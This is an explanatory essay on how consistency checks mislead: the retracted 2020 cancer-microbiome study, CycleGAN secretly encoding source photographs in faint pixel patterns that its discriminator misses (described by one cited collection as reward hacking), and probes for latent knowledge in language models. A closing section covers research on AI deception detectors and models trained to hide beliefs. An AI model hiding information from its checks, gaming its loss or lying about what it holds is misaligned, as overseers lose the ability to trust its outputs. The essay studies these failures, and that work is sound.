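The team published a full reply in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). (Sepich-Poore is the Poore of the 2020 paper.) The normalisation method is "supervised", which means that the user names a variable whose effect it should preserve. The reply corrects a common misunderstanding about which variable the team named. It was the sample type (tumour, normal tissue or blood), not the cancer type. Naming the cancer type would have made the leak blatant.

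The blog post mentioned above had assumed otherwise, and its author added a correction after hearing from Sepich-Poore. Its simulation created 200 samples in four batches, with no biological differences, and assigned each sample one of two made-up diseases. When the diseases were spread randomly over the batches, normalisation did no harm. When some batches contained more of one disease, the samples clustered by disease after normalisation but not before. However, the simulation gave the method each sample's disease, so it exaggerates the danger for the 2020 study, where cancer type could influence the normalisation only indirectly, through the centres and hospitals. Sepich-Poore and colleagues accept that this was possible in theory but consider its practical importance minimal.

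As evidence, the team compared classifiers within each of seven sequencing centres. Those trained on raw counts did as well as those trained on normalised counts, and tended to rely on the same genera. The team found human sequences in only 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, about 1%, and removing every affected genus made little difference to the results. They attribute the collapse in the counts mainly to the critics' use of a newer human genome, which did not exist in 2020. That may well be right, and it excuses the original counts, but it doesn't make them correct.

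They also repeated the whole analysis with stricter removal of human reads and a cleaned database. A classifier choosing among 24 cancer types reached an average balanced accuracy of 78.8% on tumours, or 82.5% with the critics' counting method. Always naming the most common type would have been right 8.5% of the time.

These results suggest that normalisation was not the only source of the signal, but they do not show that the rest came from microbes, because samples from one sequencing centre still came from different hospitals. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, tested this by predicting cancer type without any microbial data. The technical variables used in the normalisation gave a median AUC of 0.975. Within a single centre, the hospital alone gave 0.92. A hospital's staff, reagents and storage can all contaminate a sample,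 so a classifier could do very well by identifying the hospital from that contamination.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran their own negative controls. When they shuffled the cancer labels or the counts, performance fell sharply. But shuffling the labels breaks their link with the hospital as well as with the microbes, so performance would have fallen whichever of the two the classifier was using. The all-zero control is more informative because it removed the microbes and left the possible shortcuts in place.

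### Retraction and recount

Nature retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, expert reviewers had examined the criticisms and replies and found that some conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, but they have not given up the broader claim. A 2026 review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, describes the matter as unresolved for tissues and blood with very few microbes. Both sides have commercial interests. Members of the original team had filed patents and founded a company, Micronoma, and several of the critics have applied for a patent on bacteria as markers of prostate cancer.

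Two studies published in September 2025 re-examined whether cancers have distinctive microbes. In one, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues used a different collection, the British 100,000 Genomes Project, where technical differences between samples were much smaller. They could therefore leave out the correction that had caused the earlier errors. Among 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer, only colorectal tumours had microbes distinct enough to identify them reliably. When the classifier called a tumour colorectal, it was right 95% of the time. For oral cancers the figure was 45%, and the median over all the classifiers was 18%, even though their median AUC was 0.85. Anyone looking only at the AUC could easily have concluded that most cancers have a recognisable microbial signature.

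The result makes biological sense because the bowel, unlike the brain, is full of bacteria. It also held in data from TCGA. The other September study, by Ge and colleagues, produced new counts for TCGA and found far fewer microbes than the 2020 paper had. When Gihawi, Wood and colleagues analysed those counts, colorectal and head and neck tumours again stood out. Of the 85 genera that distinguished colorectal tumours in this analysis, 69 also did so in the British data.

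Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to the original idea in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*. They compared the counts from Ge's group with the 2024 counts from Sepich-Poore's group. For most of the 24 cancer types, the two profiles of the same cancer resembled each other more than they resembled profiles of other cancers. They conclude that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing. The agreement is good evidence against an error in just one of the two procedures. But both groups started from the same sequenced tumours, so any contamination from the hospitals would appear in both sets of counts. Weyuker's pseudo-oracle has the same weakness, since two programs can agree because they share a fault.

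### No record of the microbes

The labels were reliable because doctors knew which cancer each patient had, and the classifiers often predicted it correctly. But nobody knew which microbes were in the tumours. TCGA's laboratories were studying human genes, so they had not taken the precautions that microbiologists use, such as sequencing blank samples to detect contamination from reagents. For nearly all of the 1,993 genera, the only evidence that a tumour contained them was the output of the software whose accuracy was in question.

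Poore and colleagues took care to validate their results. They divided the raw counts randomly into two halves, normalised each half separately, and tested the classifiers trained on each half on the other. Performance was very similar. But both halves contained the same hospitals with the same mix of cancers, so the normalisation could introduce the same artefacts into both. They also obtained similar results when they counted the microbes with a second program, but they passed its output through the same normalisation. Finally, they discarded up to 92.3% of the data as possible contamination, but they did this before the normalisation, so it could not remove anything the normalisation added.

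Doctors had tested some of the patients for a handful of viruses, which provided an independent check on the 2020 counts. The counts agreed with the papillomavirus tests and with patients' histories of hepatitis B. This was evidence that the method could detect a virus present in large amounts. It did not rule out false positives among the hundreds of genera that nobody had tested for, though it probably made them more believable.

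Even the newer counts give mixed results on this kind of check. Ma and colleagues compared both sets with clinical records and found good agreement for papillomavirus but poor agreement for hepatitis B and *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach cancer. For Epstein-Barr virus in stomach tumours, they used the activity of the virus's genes as the standard. The counts from Ge's group matched it fairly well, while those from Sepich-Poore's group missed the virus in every tumour.

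The names of the microbes revealed the error. In the full 2020 data, the most useful genus for identifying cervical cancer was the one that includes human papillomavirus. In the most strictly cleaned version, it was a genus of viruses found in grapevines, and for prostate cancer it was a microbe from hydrothermal vents on the sea floor. People who knew some microbiology found this absurd, much as doctors had when asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia. They could investigate because Poore and colleagues had published their counts and code.

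However, researchers cannot count on such errors to look implausible. The normalisation took no account of whether a microbe made biological sense. If the telltale value had fallen on a common gut bacterium, the same false result would have looked like a discovery.

### Errors that travel with the data

Publishing the data allowed others to find the error but also helped it spread. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues list more than a dozen studies that had downloaded the 2020 tables. Some used the raw counts and inherited the human DNA. One of these reported different microbes in the breast tumours of Asian, Black and white women. Others used the normalised values and inherited the marks as well. One of these proposed a set of 15 microbes to predict breast cancer survival. The set came from a model that included a heat-loving organism from deep-sea vents. The critics did not find this organism in the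 breast cancer samples they recounted.

A dozen papers linking microbes to cancer are closer to one observation than to a dozen confirmations if they all use the same table. Careful statistics in the later papers cannot correct errors in that table. Sepich-Poore and colleagues cite some support from separate samples, including a study that used 811 contamination controls. Such evidence deserves more weight than any number of further analyses of the 2020 tables.

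Work that relied on the normalised data took longer to correct. A 2022 paper had used the data to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. In their *Retraction Note* to that paper, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) report that they reanalysed their data with an updated procedure and could not reproduce the results. The note appeared more than a year after Nature's retraction. In April 2026, Ma and colleagues noted that researchers were still citing and using the early, error-prone profiles of the TCGA tumours.

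## An image translator that hid the original in its output

In the cancer study, normalisation accidentally left traces of each sample's origin in the data. A network can also learn to add such traces itself if they lower its training loss. This happened with CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of image into another, introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park et al., 2017).

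One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks was to turn aerial photographs into street maps. They trained the network on a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, with no information about which belonged together, so training had no correct output to compare with. Matching pairs did exist for this task, and they used them for evaluation. They note that for other tasks, such as turning a horse into a zebra, the desired output is not even well defined.

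### Two requirements in place of an answer key

CycleGAN simultaneously trains a translator $G$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a translator $F$, which turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Training imposes two requirements in place of correct answers.

The outputs must look real. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell real maps from generated ones, and $G$ learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as real. A second discriminator does the same for photographs. This requirement does not ensure that a map matches its photograph, because $G$ could turn a photograph of a harbour into a realistic map of some other town.

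Translating back must also recover the original, much as a sentence translated from English into French and back should come out unchanged. Zhu and colleagues expressed this as the cycle-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between a photograph and the result of translating it into a map and back. The second term is the same sum for a map translated into a photograph and back. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all photographs or all maps. Training minimises the sum of the two realism losses and ten times this cycle loss.

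CycleGAN produced much better results than earlier unpaired methods. When people were shown a real map next to a generated one and asked to pick the real one, they chose CycleGAN's map in 23.2% of trials. They would have chosen it in 50% if the two had been indistinguishable. None of the four competing methods got above 2.6%. Zhu and colleagues observed that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even though a photograph contains far more detail than a map.

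### Dots on a white roof

That last observation should not have been possible if the map contained only what was visible in it, because many different photographs fit the same map. A map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) investigated this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in exactly the same places in the reconstructed photograph.

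Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast and found faint variation throughout the areas that had looked plain. A real map treated the same way had no such pattern. $G$ had learned to store the photograph's details in the map, and $F$ had learned to recover them.

To find out what kind of signal carried the details, they added random noise $z$ to the generated map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

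$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\lVert F(G(x) + z) - F(G(x))\rVert_1\big]$$

$V$ came close to its maximum once the noise reached about 3 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too little to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But smooth noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the stored information was therefore in faint differences between nearby pixels, and much less was in the map's broad shapes.

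They also tried to locate the record of a single object. They pasted a tree at two places on a grass field in the photograph, one at a time, and noted how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. The change for one tree spread far beyond the tree's position, although the tree still appeared in the reconstruction when they masked the distant pixels. The same change did not reliably produce a tree when they added it to the map of a different photograph, so the pattern was not a general symbol for "tree".

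Finally, they chose a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated map $y$, and adjusted the map's pixels step by step to minimise $\lVert F(y) - x^*\rVert$. For almost any starting map, an imperceptible change made $F$ produce the chosen photograph. This is an adversarial attack, a small alteration designed to force a particular output from a network. Chu and colleagues point out that the cycle loss has nearly the same form, so ordinary training amounts to a continual attack on $F$ by $G$. Training $F$ on the same loss makes it easier to attack, and the change needed shrank as training went on.

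### Why the loss could not show it

The designers hoped that the visible content of the map would carry the information needed to reconstruct the photograph. But the cycle loss compares only the original photograph with the reconstruction. It doesn't measure how the map carries the information, so an invisible pattern that helps restore the photograph can lower the loss just as a visible street can.

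A translator that used only visible content would have had a higher loss. A grey roof gives no clue about the dots, so $F$ would have had to guess, and the loss would have penalised every wrong guess. The only sign of the problem in the loss was that it was too low, and noticing this required estimating how low it could get without hidden information.

A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the translation is right. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) gives an example in which the task was to colour each part of a video-game street scene by type of object. CycleGAN coloured a car as partly building and partly tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. The same question arises when researchers use consistency as a stand-in for truth in language models.

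*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, classes the case as reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. It also describes the case as collusion between models, which fits in the limited sense that both translators were trained to reduce the same loss. The experiments give no evidence of a plan to deceive anyone, and gradient descent can find a pattern that lowers the loss without one.

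The discriminator was supposed to reject unrealistic maps, but the pattern was very faint. Bashkirova and colleagues add that the discriminator is never given a real and a generated map of the same place, and that comparing them would make the difference easier to detect.

### Blocking the hidden pattern

Since a little noise destroys the pattern, Bashkirova and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding noise to every generated map during training, before $F$ translates it back. They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction.

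To measure how much the translator hid, they replaced every colour in its output with the nearest colour used in real label maps, which removes faint variation, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. The video-game scenes came with correct labels, so they could also check the translations directly. The accuracy below is averaged over object types.

| Method | Rise in reconstruction error | Accuracy of the translation |
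|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 22.6% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 24.0% |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 23.7% |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 7.5% |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 | 12.6% |
| Network trained on correct pairs | Not measured | 40.4% |

Both repairs greatly reduced the hiding but made the translations only slightly more accurate. UNIT and MUNIT, two other unpaired methods, seemed to hide even less but were much less accurate. (Poor reconstructions also have less room to get worse when the pattern disappears.) A test for hidden information can show that a reconstruction is misleading, but a method can pass the test and still produce incorrect translations.

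Noise helped more in a system that already had correct labels. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, trained a network to label real street scenes and added a step that reconstructed the photograph from the labels, hoping the extra task would improve the labelling. Noise raised the standard accuracy measure by 5.7 percentage points, to 4.9 points above a network with no reconstruction step, so without noise the step had made the labelling slightly worse.

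In other settings the pattern was harder to remove. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes an existing method that erased wrinkles and moles when it added glasses to a face, yet restored them when the same network removed the glasses. Gao and colleagues tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited images during training, but the network still satisfied the cycle loss without showing the details. Flipping and rotation may have failed because they move a pattern without erasing it. The failure of blurring is more surprising, and may mean that the network learned a pattern coarse enough to survive it.

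Gao and colleagues exposed the hidden details by asking the network to change nothing, so the correct output was known to be the original photograph. The output had lost hair detail and wrinkles, but a second pass restored them almost perfectly. The network could be trained to return the original in this case, but they found that it then tended to leave faces unchanged when it should have edited them. They instead passed the fine detail directly to the last stages of the network, which reduced the need to hide it, and added a discriminator to check whether the output had realistic fine detail.

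Hidden patterns can also corrupt the labels for another model. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images, which could then be used to train a program to find real nuclei. In one case the image showed only one nucleus, yet CycleGAN recovered the drawing from it almost perfectly, with all its nuclei. A missing nucleus hardly makes an image less realistic, so the discriminator would barely penalize it. Anyone who used such a drawing as the image's label would train the program to find nuclei where none were visible.

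Utz and colleagues compared three ways of filtering the image before translating it back into a drawing. Removing the finest half of the detail raised the program's score on one set of real images from 68.6% to 74.0%. A denoising network raised it to 74.7%, although some hidden information still got through. Adding noise made training so unstable that the score averaged 50.3% and varied enormously between runs. Even with the best filtering, the images did not match the original drawings, but they did match the reconstructed drawings, so Utz and colleagues used the reconstructed drawings as the labels.

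### StegoGAN

Suppressing the hidden pattern makes it impossible for the network to recover map features that no photograph can show, such as place names. The network has to restore these names when it turns a map into a photograph and back, but they cannot visibly appear in the photograph. When it turns a photograph into a map, it may invent names, because the discriminator is trained on real maps, which have them.

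Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore gave this information a channel of its own in *StegoGAN*. Chu and colleagues had suggested something similar, an extra image layer in which to store what the map could not show. StegoGAN works roughly as follows:

1. As the network translates a map into a photograph, a small additional network scores each internal feature between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to have no counterpart in photographs.
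2. The main network builds the photograph only from the part of the features that does have a counterpart.
3. Faint noise added to the photograph destroys any hidden pattern.
4. The rest of the features bypass the photograph and go directly to the network that reconstructs the map.
5. A penalty keeps this bypass small, since otherwise everything could pass through it.

During training, the network that turns photographs into maps also receives these bypassed features, which reduces the pressure on it to invent place names. After training, it receives only the photograph.

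Wu and colleagues tested StegoGAN on places for which they had a correct map without names, so any name in the output was invented. StegoGAN got 66.1% of pixels nearly right, compared with 54.5% for the next best method and 15.1% for CycleGAN. They also trained the models on target images of which 60% contained tumours, then used them to translate scans of healthy brains. A tumour detector flagged 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels in StegoGAN's output and 21.9 in CycleGAN's. In a third test, the missing feature was motorways, and StegoGAN invented none.

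The method works without anyone marking the place names, but someone has to decide how much to let through the bypass. Wu and colleagues concede that whether a feature has a counterpart is subjective, and some versions of the network also treated motorways and rivers as having none. In their tests, they could judge the settings against correct maps. A hospital translating scans without matching pairs would find it much harder to tell whether the network had removed an invented tumour or a real one.

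### Consistent translations that are still wrong

Even a translator that hides nothing can satisfy both requirements and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to turn upright digits into rotated ones, and that 3s and 4s are equally common. One network could turn every 3 into a rotated 4 and every 4 into a rotated 3, and the other could swap them back. The outputs would look real, each digit would appear in the right proportion, and the second network could recover every original image.

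Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) prove the general result in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*. Let $\varphi$ be a reversible rearrangement of the photographs that leaves their overall distribution unchanged, and suppose that $G$ and $F$ have zero loss. Replace $G$ with $G'(x) = G(\varphi(x))$ and $F$ with $F'(y) = \varphi^{-1}(F(y))$. Then

$$F'(G'(x)) = \varphi^{-1}\big(F(G(\varphi(x)))\big) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$$

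Translating an image and then translating it back still recovers the original exactly, and the outputs have the same distribution as before, so the loss is still zero. But the translation is different unless $\varphi$ changes nothing. Moriakov and colleagues show that such rearrangements exist under mild conditions and that networks can learn them. Zhu and colleagues had already seen something like this in practice, when CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings.

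Cycle losses are still in use. *UniCycleFlow* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single network for both directions but still penalizes pixel differences between an image and the version translated there and back. The paper compares methods on ten translation tasks, including photographs to maps, using two scores for how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images. These scores don't measure whether a map shows the right streets. In Wu and colleagues' test with place names, StegoGAN and a rival method had similar realism on one of these scores (58.4 and 60.2, where lower is better), but StegoGAN got 66.1% of pixels nearly right and the rival only 48.8%.

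Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one correctly matched pair can be enough ground truth to identify the right translation. The proof requires, among other things, that each part of the input affects only certain parts of the output, in a pattern that lets the method tell the input parts apart. With real images, they found that up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results. The proof also assumes that the correct translation is reversible. This holds for rotated digits but not for street maps, where the same grey roof may represent a roof with black dots or a roof without them.

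## Searching a language model for what it knows

CycleGAN's designers used consistency in place of correct translations, and researchers have tried a similar approach with language models. A language model may write something false even though its internal calculations contain the right answer. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce answers that raters like may make errors that raters miss. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore proposed reading the answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. They wanted a method that needs no labels because people may be unable to label the questions that matter most.

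### Contrast-consistent search

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns and colleagues hoped that few other features inside a language model would have this property, and designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for it:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at the end of each text.
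3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". Without this normalisation, the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Fit a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust the weights to minimise a loss that contains no correct answers.

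If the probe gives the "yes" text the probability $p^+$ and the "no" text $p^-$, the loss for that question is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, for confidence, penalises any pair in which neither number is close to zero. Some examples:

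| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get an answer, the method averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. This gives 0.85 in the first row, which means "yes", and 0.15 in the last row, which means "no". The loss is the same in both rows, so it cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which requires an answer key. They also describe a way to settle the direction without one.

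They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Its accuracy, averaged over five language models of the time, was 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The CCS probe seemed to find the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, which was encouraging.

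### Other features that satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give the "yes" text 1 and the "no" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so no probe can have a lower loss.

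The same is true of probes that fall short of a perfect loss. Swapping the two probabilities reverses the answer and leaves the loss unchanged, as the first and last rows of the table show, and the swap can be made for any selection of questions. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar transformation to prove that, for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

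These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. For example, a simple probe may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters. Which feature training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the fitting procedure, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

They first tested unsupervised probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the task of telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The probes did well on ordinary prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, now separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

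Real data rarely contains anything so odd, so the next experiment inserted an opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes' predictions matched Alice's opinion and depended little on the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one attributed to Alice.

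A third version left her opinion implicit. In the prompt's examples, Alice named the topic of each text correctly, except that she mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but classified other topics well. Two simpler unsupervised methods were mostly correct. This result is less certain than the others, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models (*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024).

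Probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answers. The unsupervised methods had picked whichever feature was most prominent. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS agreed closely with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. The consistency requirement may therefore have contributed little to the original results.

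### Why more consistency does not help much

One might hope to fix this by requiring more of the probe than agreement between a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that this cannot work by itself. Let $x$ be a statement and $C$ the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

$$P(x \text{ and } C) + P(\text{not } x \text{ or not } C) = 1$$

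"True and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the requirement just as well as "true" does, and so does every other property paired with its opposite. Adding more rules of probability would exclude some of these alternatives but leave a great many.

In their own test of CCS on LLaMA 30b, the loss fell as low as 0.003 while accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers they examined, the probe had simply learned which sentences contained a negation. At one of these layers, it gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01. Normalisation is supposed to remove this difference, but it did not.

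Training on labelled statements does not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained other probes on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. These probes were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated versions of them. Adding negations to the training data helped less than one would expect. The deeper difficulty is that researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and for those statements, being true and being commonly believed almost always coincide.

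### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. The word "banana" can distract a probe even though it appears in both texts of a pair and ought to cancel out. Their explanation is that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "banana", which differ within a pair.

Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations of each pair. The average keeps what the texts have in common, such as the inserted word, and cancels the contrast between a true answer and a false one. The method then groups pairs with similar averages and applies the usual normalisation within each group. In the random-word test on the model Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%. A related method based on principal components improved from 51% to 81%,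 and a probe trained on labels reached 94%.

For this to work, the distraction has to be strong enough to sort the pairs into groups. Each group also needs some questions whose answer is "yes" and some whose answer is "no". If every answer in a group were "yes", subtracting the group's averages would remove the truth along with the distraction.

Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not distinguish what a model represents as true from what it represents some character as believing. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same problem, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone's. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, which people could examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps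 a model predict internet text.

### Labels that predict one another

A more recent approach looks for a good set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call theirs internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It gives a set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

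To compute $\mathcal{P}$, the researchers show the model all the labelled examples but one and record the log probability it assigns to the missing label. They repeat this for every example and add up the results. $\mathcal{I}$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{I}$. Without $\mathcal{I}$, labelling everything "true" could score very well.

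The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of CCS and of training on supplied labels.

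| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

In the last task, the supplied labels came from one person per example, and the test labels from a majority of four people.

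Wen and colleagues also used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. A third model scored the two assistants, so the comparison partly measures agreement with that model.

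ICM did no better than chance when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because mentioning the sun is not part of a model's concept of a good poem. The method can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model, which is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' findings for probes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that supports the same conclusion. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that the pretrained model can easily predict. This preference helps most when the model closely approximates whatever generates the correct answers. A misconception common in the training text could presumably be very coherent.

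In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods work on less convenient data. In place of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. They compared this with CCS, other probes and "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from labels on a simple task in the hope that they will work on a difficult one. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

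- **Prominent distractions:** When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation cost most of them less than five. When asked whether political statements were factually correct, all the methods except one kind of ensemble gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.
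- **Unbalanced data:** The task was to recognise malicious computer commands after training on examples that were at least 99% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe achieved an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.
- **Questions without an answer:** The researchers mixed mathematics with statements of political values, for which the right response is to be unsure. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics.

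Combining many probes, or adding easy labelled data to CCS, helped in some of these tests but not reliably. The researchers also tried cluster normalisation on a few of the datasets and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

### Scoring against known answers

The researchers measured every accuracy above on questions whose answers they already had. They kept these answers out of training but often used them to make other choices. For example, Wen and colleagues reported the best CCS result over all layers of the model and both directions of the probe. A user without the answers could not choose this way, and could not rely on the loss instead, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had a very low loss but gave nearly random answers.

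Such tests show that a method can recover answers that people know, but they are much weaker evidence that it works on questions where people are mistaken or have no idea. A probe that tracks what well-informed people believe would do very well on any benchmark that such people had labelled. Levinstein and Herrmann note that it might even beat a probe for truth if some of the labels were wrong. Questions that invite popular misconceptions can show whether a probe tracks popular or expert belief, but not whether a probe that matches expert belief is tracking the truth.

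Wen and colleagues came closer to the intended use with a test in which the task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was by a woman. People were right only 60% of the time, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so true labels were available. ICM reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for training on those labels. This is good evidence that the method can do better than human judgement. However, the test still concerned a fact that someone could record, and a concept that the model had evidently learned from ordinary text.

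Canavan and colleagues warn that where no such record exists, a failure could go unnoticed until it had serious consequences. This could happen, for example, if a company used these methods to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss.

### Deciding when a model is lying

Many researchers want to use such probes to catch a model that says one thing and represents another as true. To measure how well a lie detector works, they need examples of lies and of honest statements. Under the usual definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says. A false statement may be a mistake, so researchers also have to establish what the model believes.

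*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that current examples of deception by AIs are too ambiguous for evaluating a detector. The paper treats a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. In one well-known test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, which counts as dishonest in the test. But it also describes the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

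A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini's beliefs about itself had probably changed, in which case "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without any aim of misleading her.

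In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One of these models treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it says it has no information.

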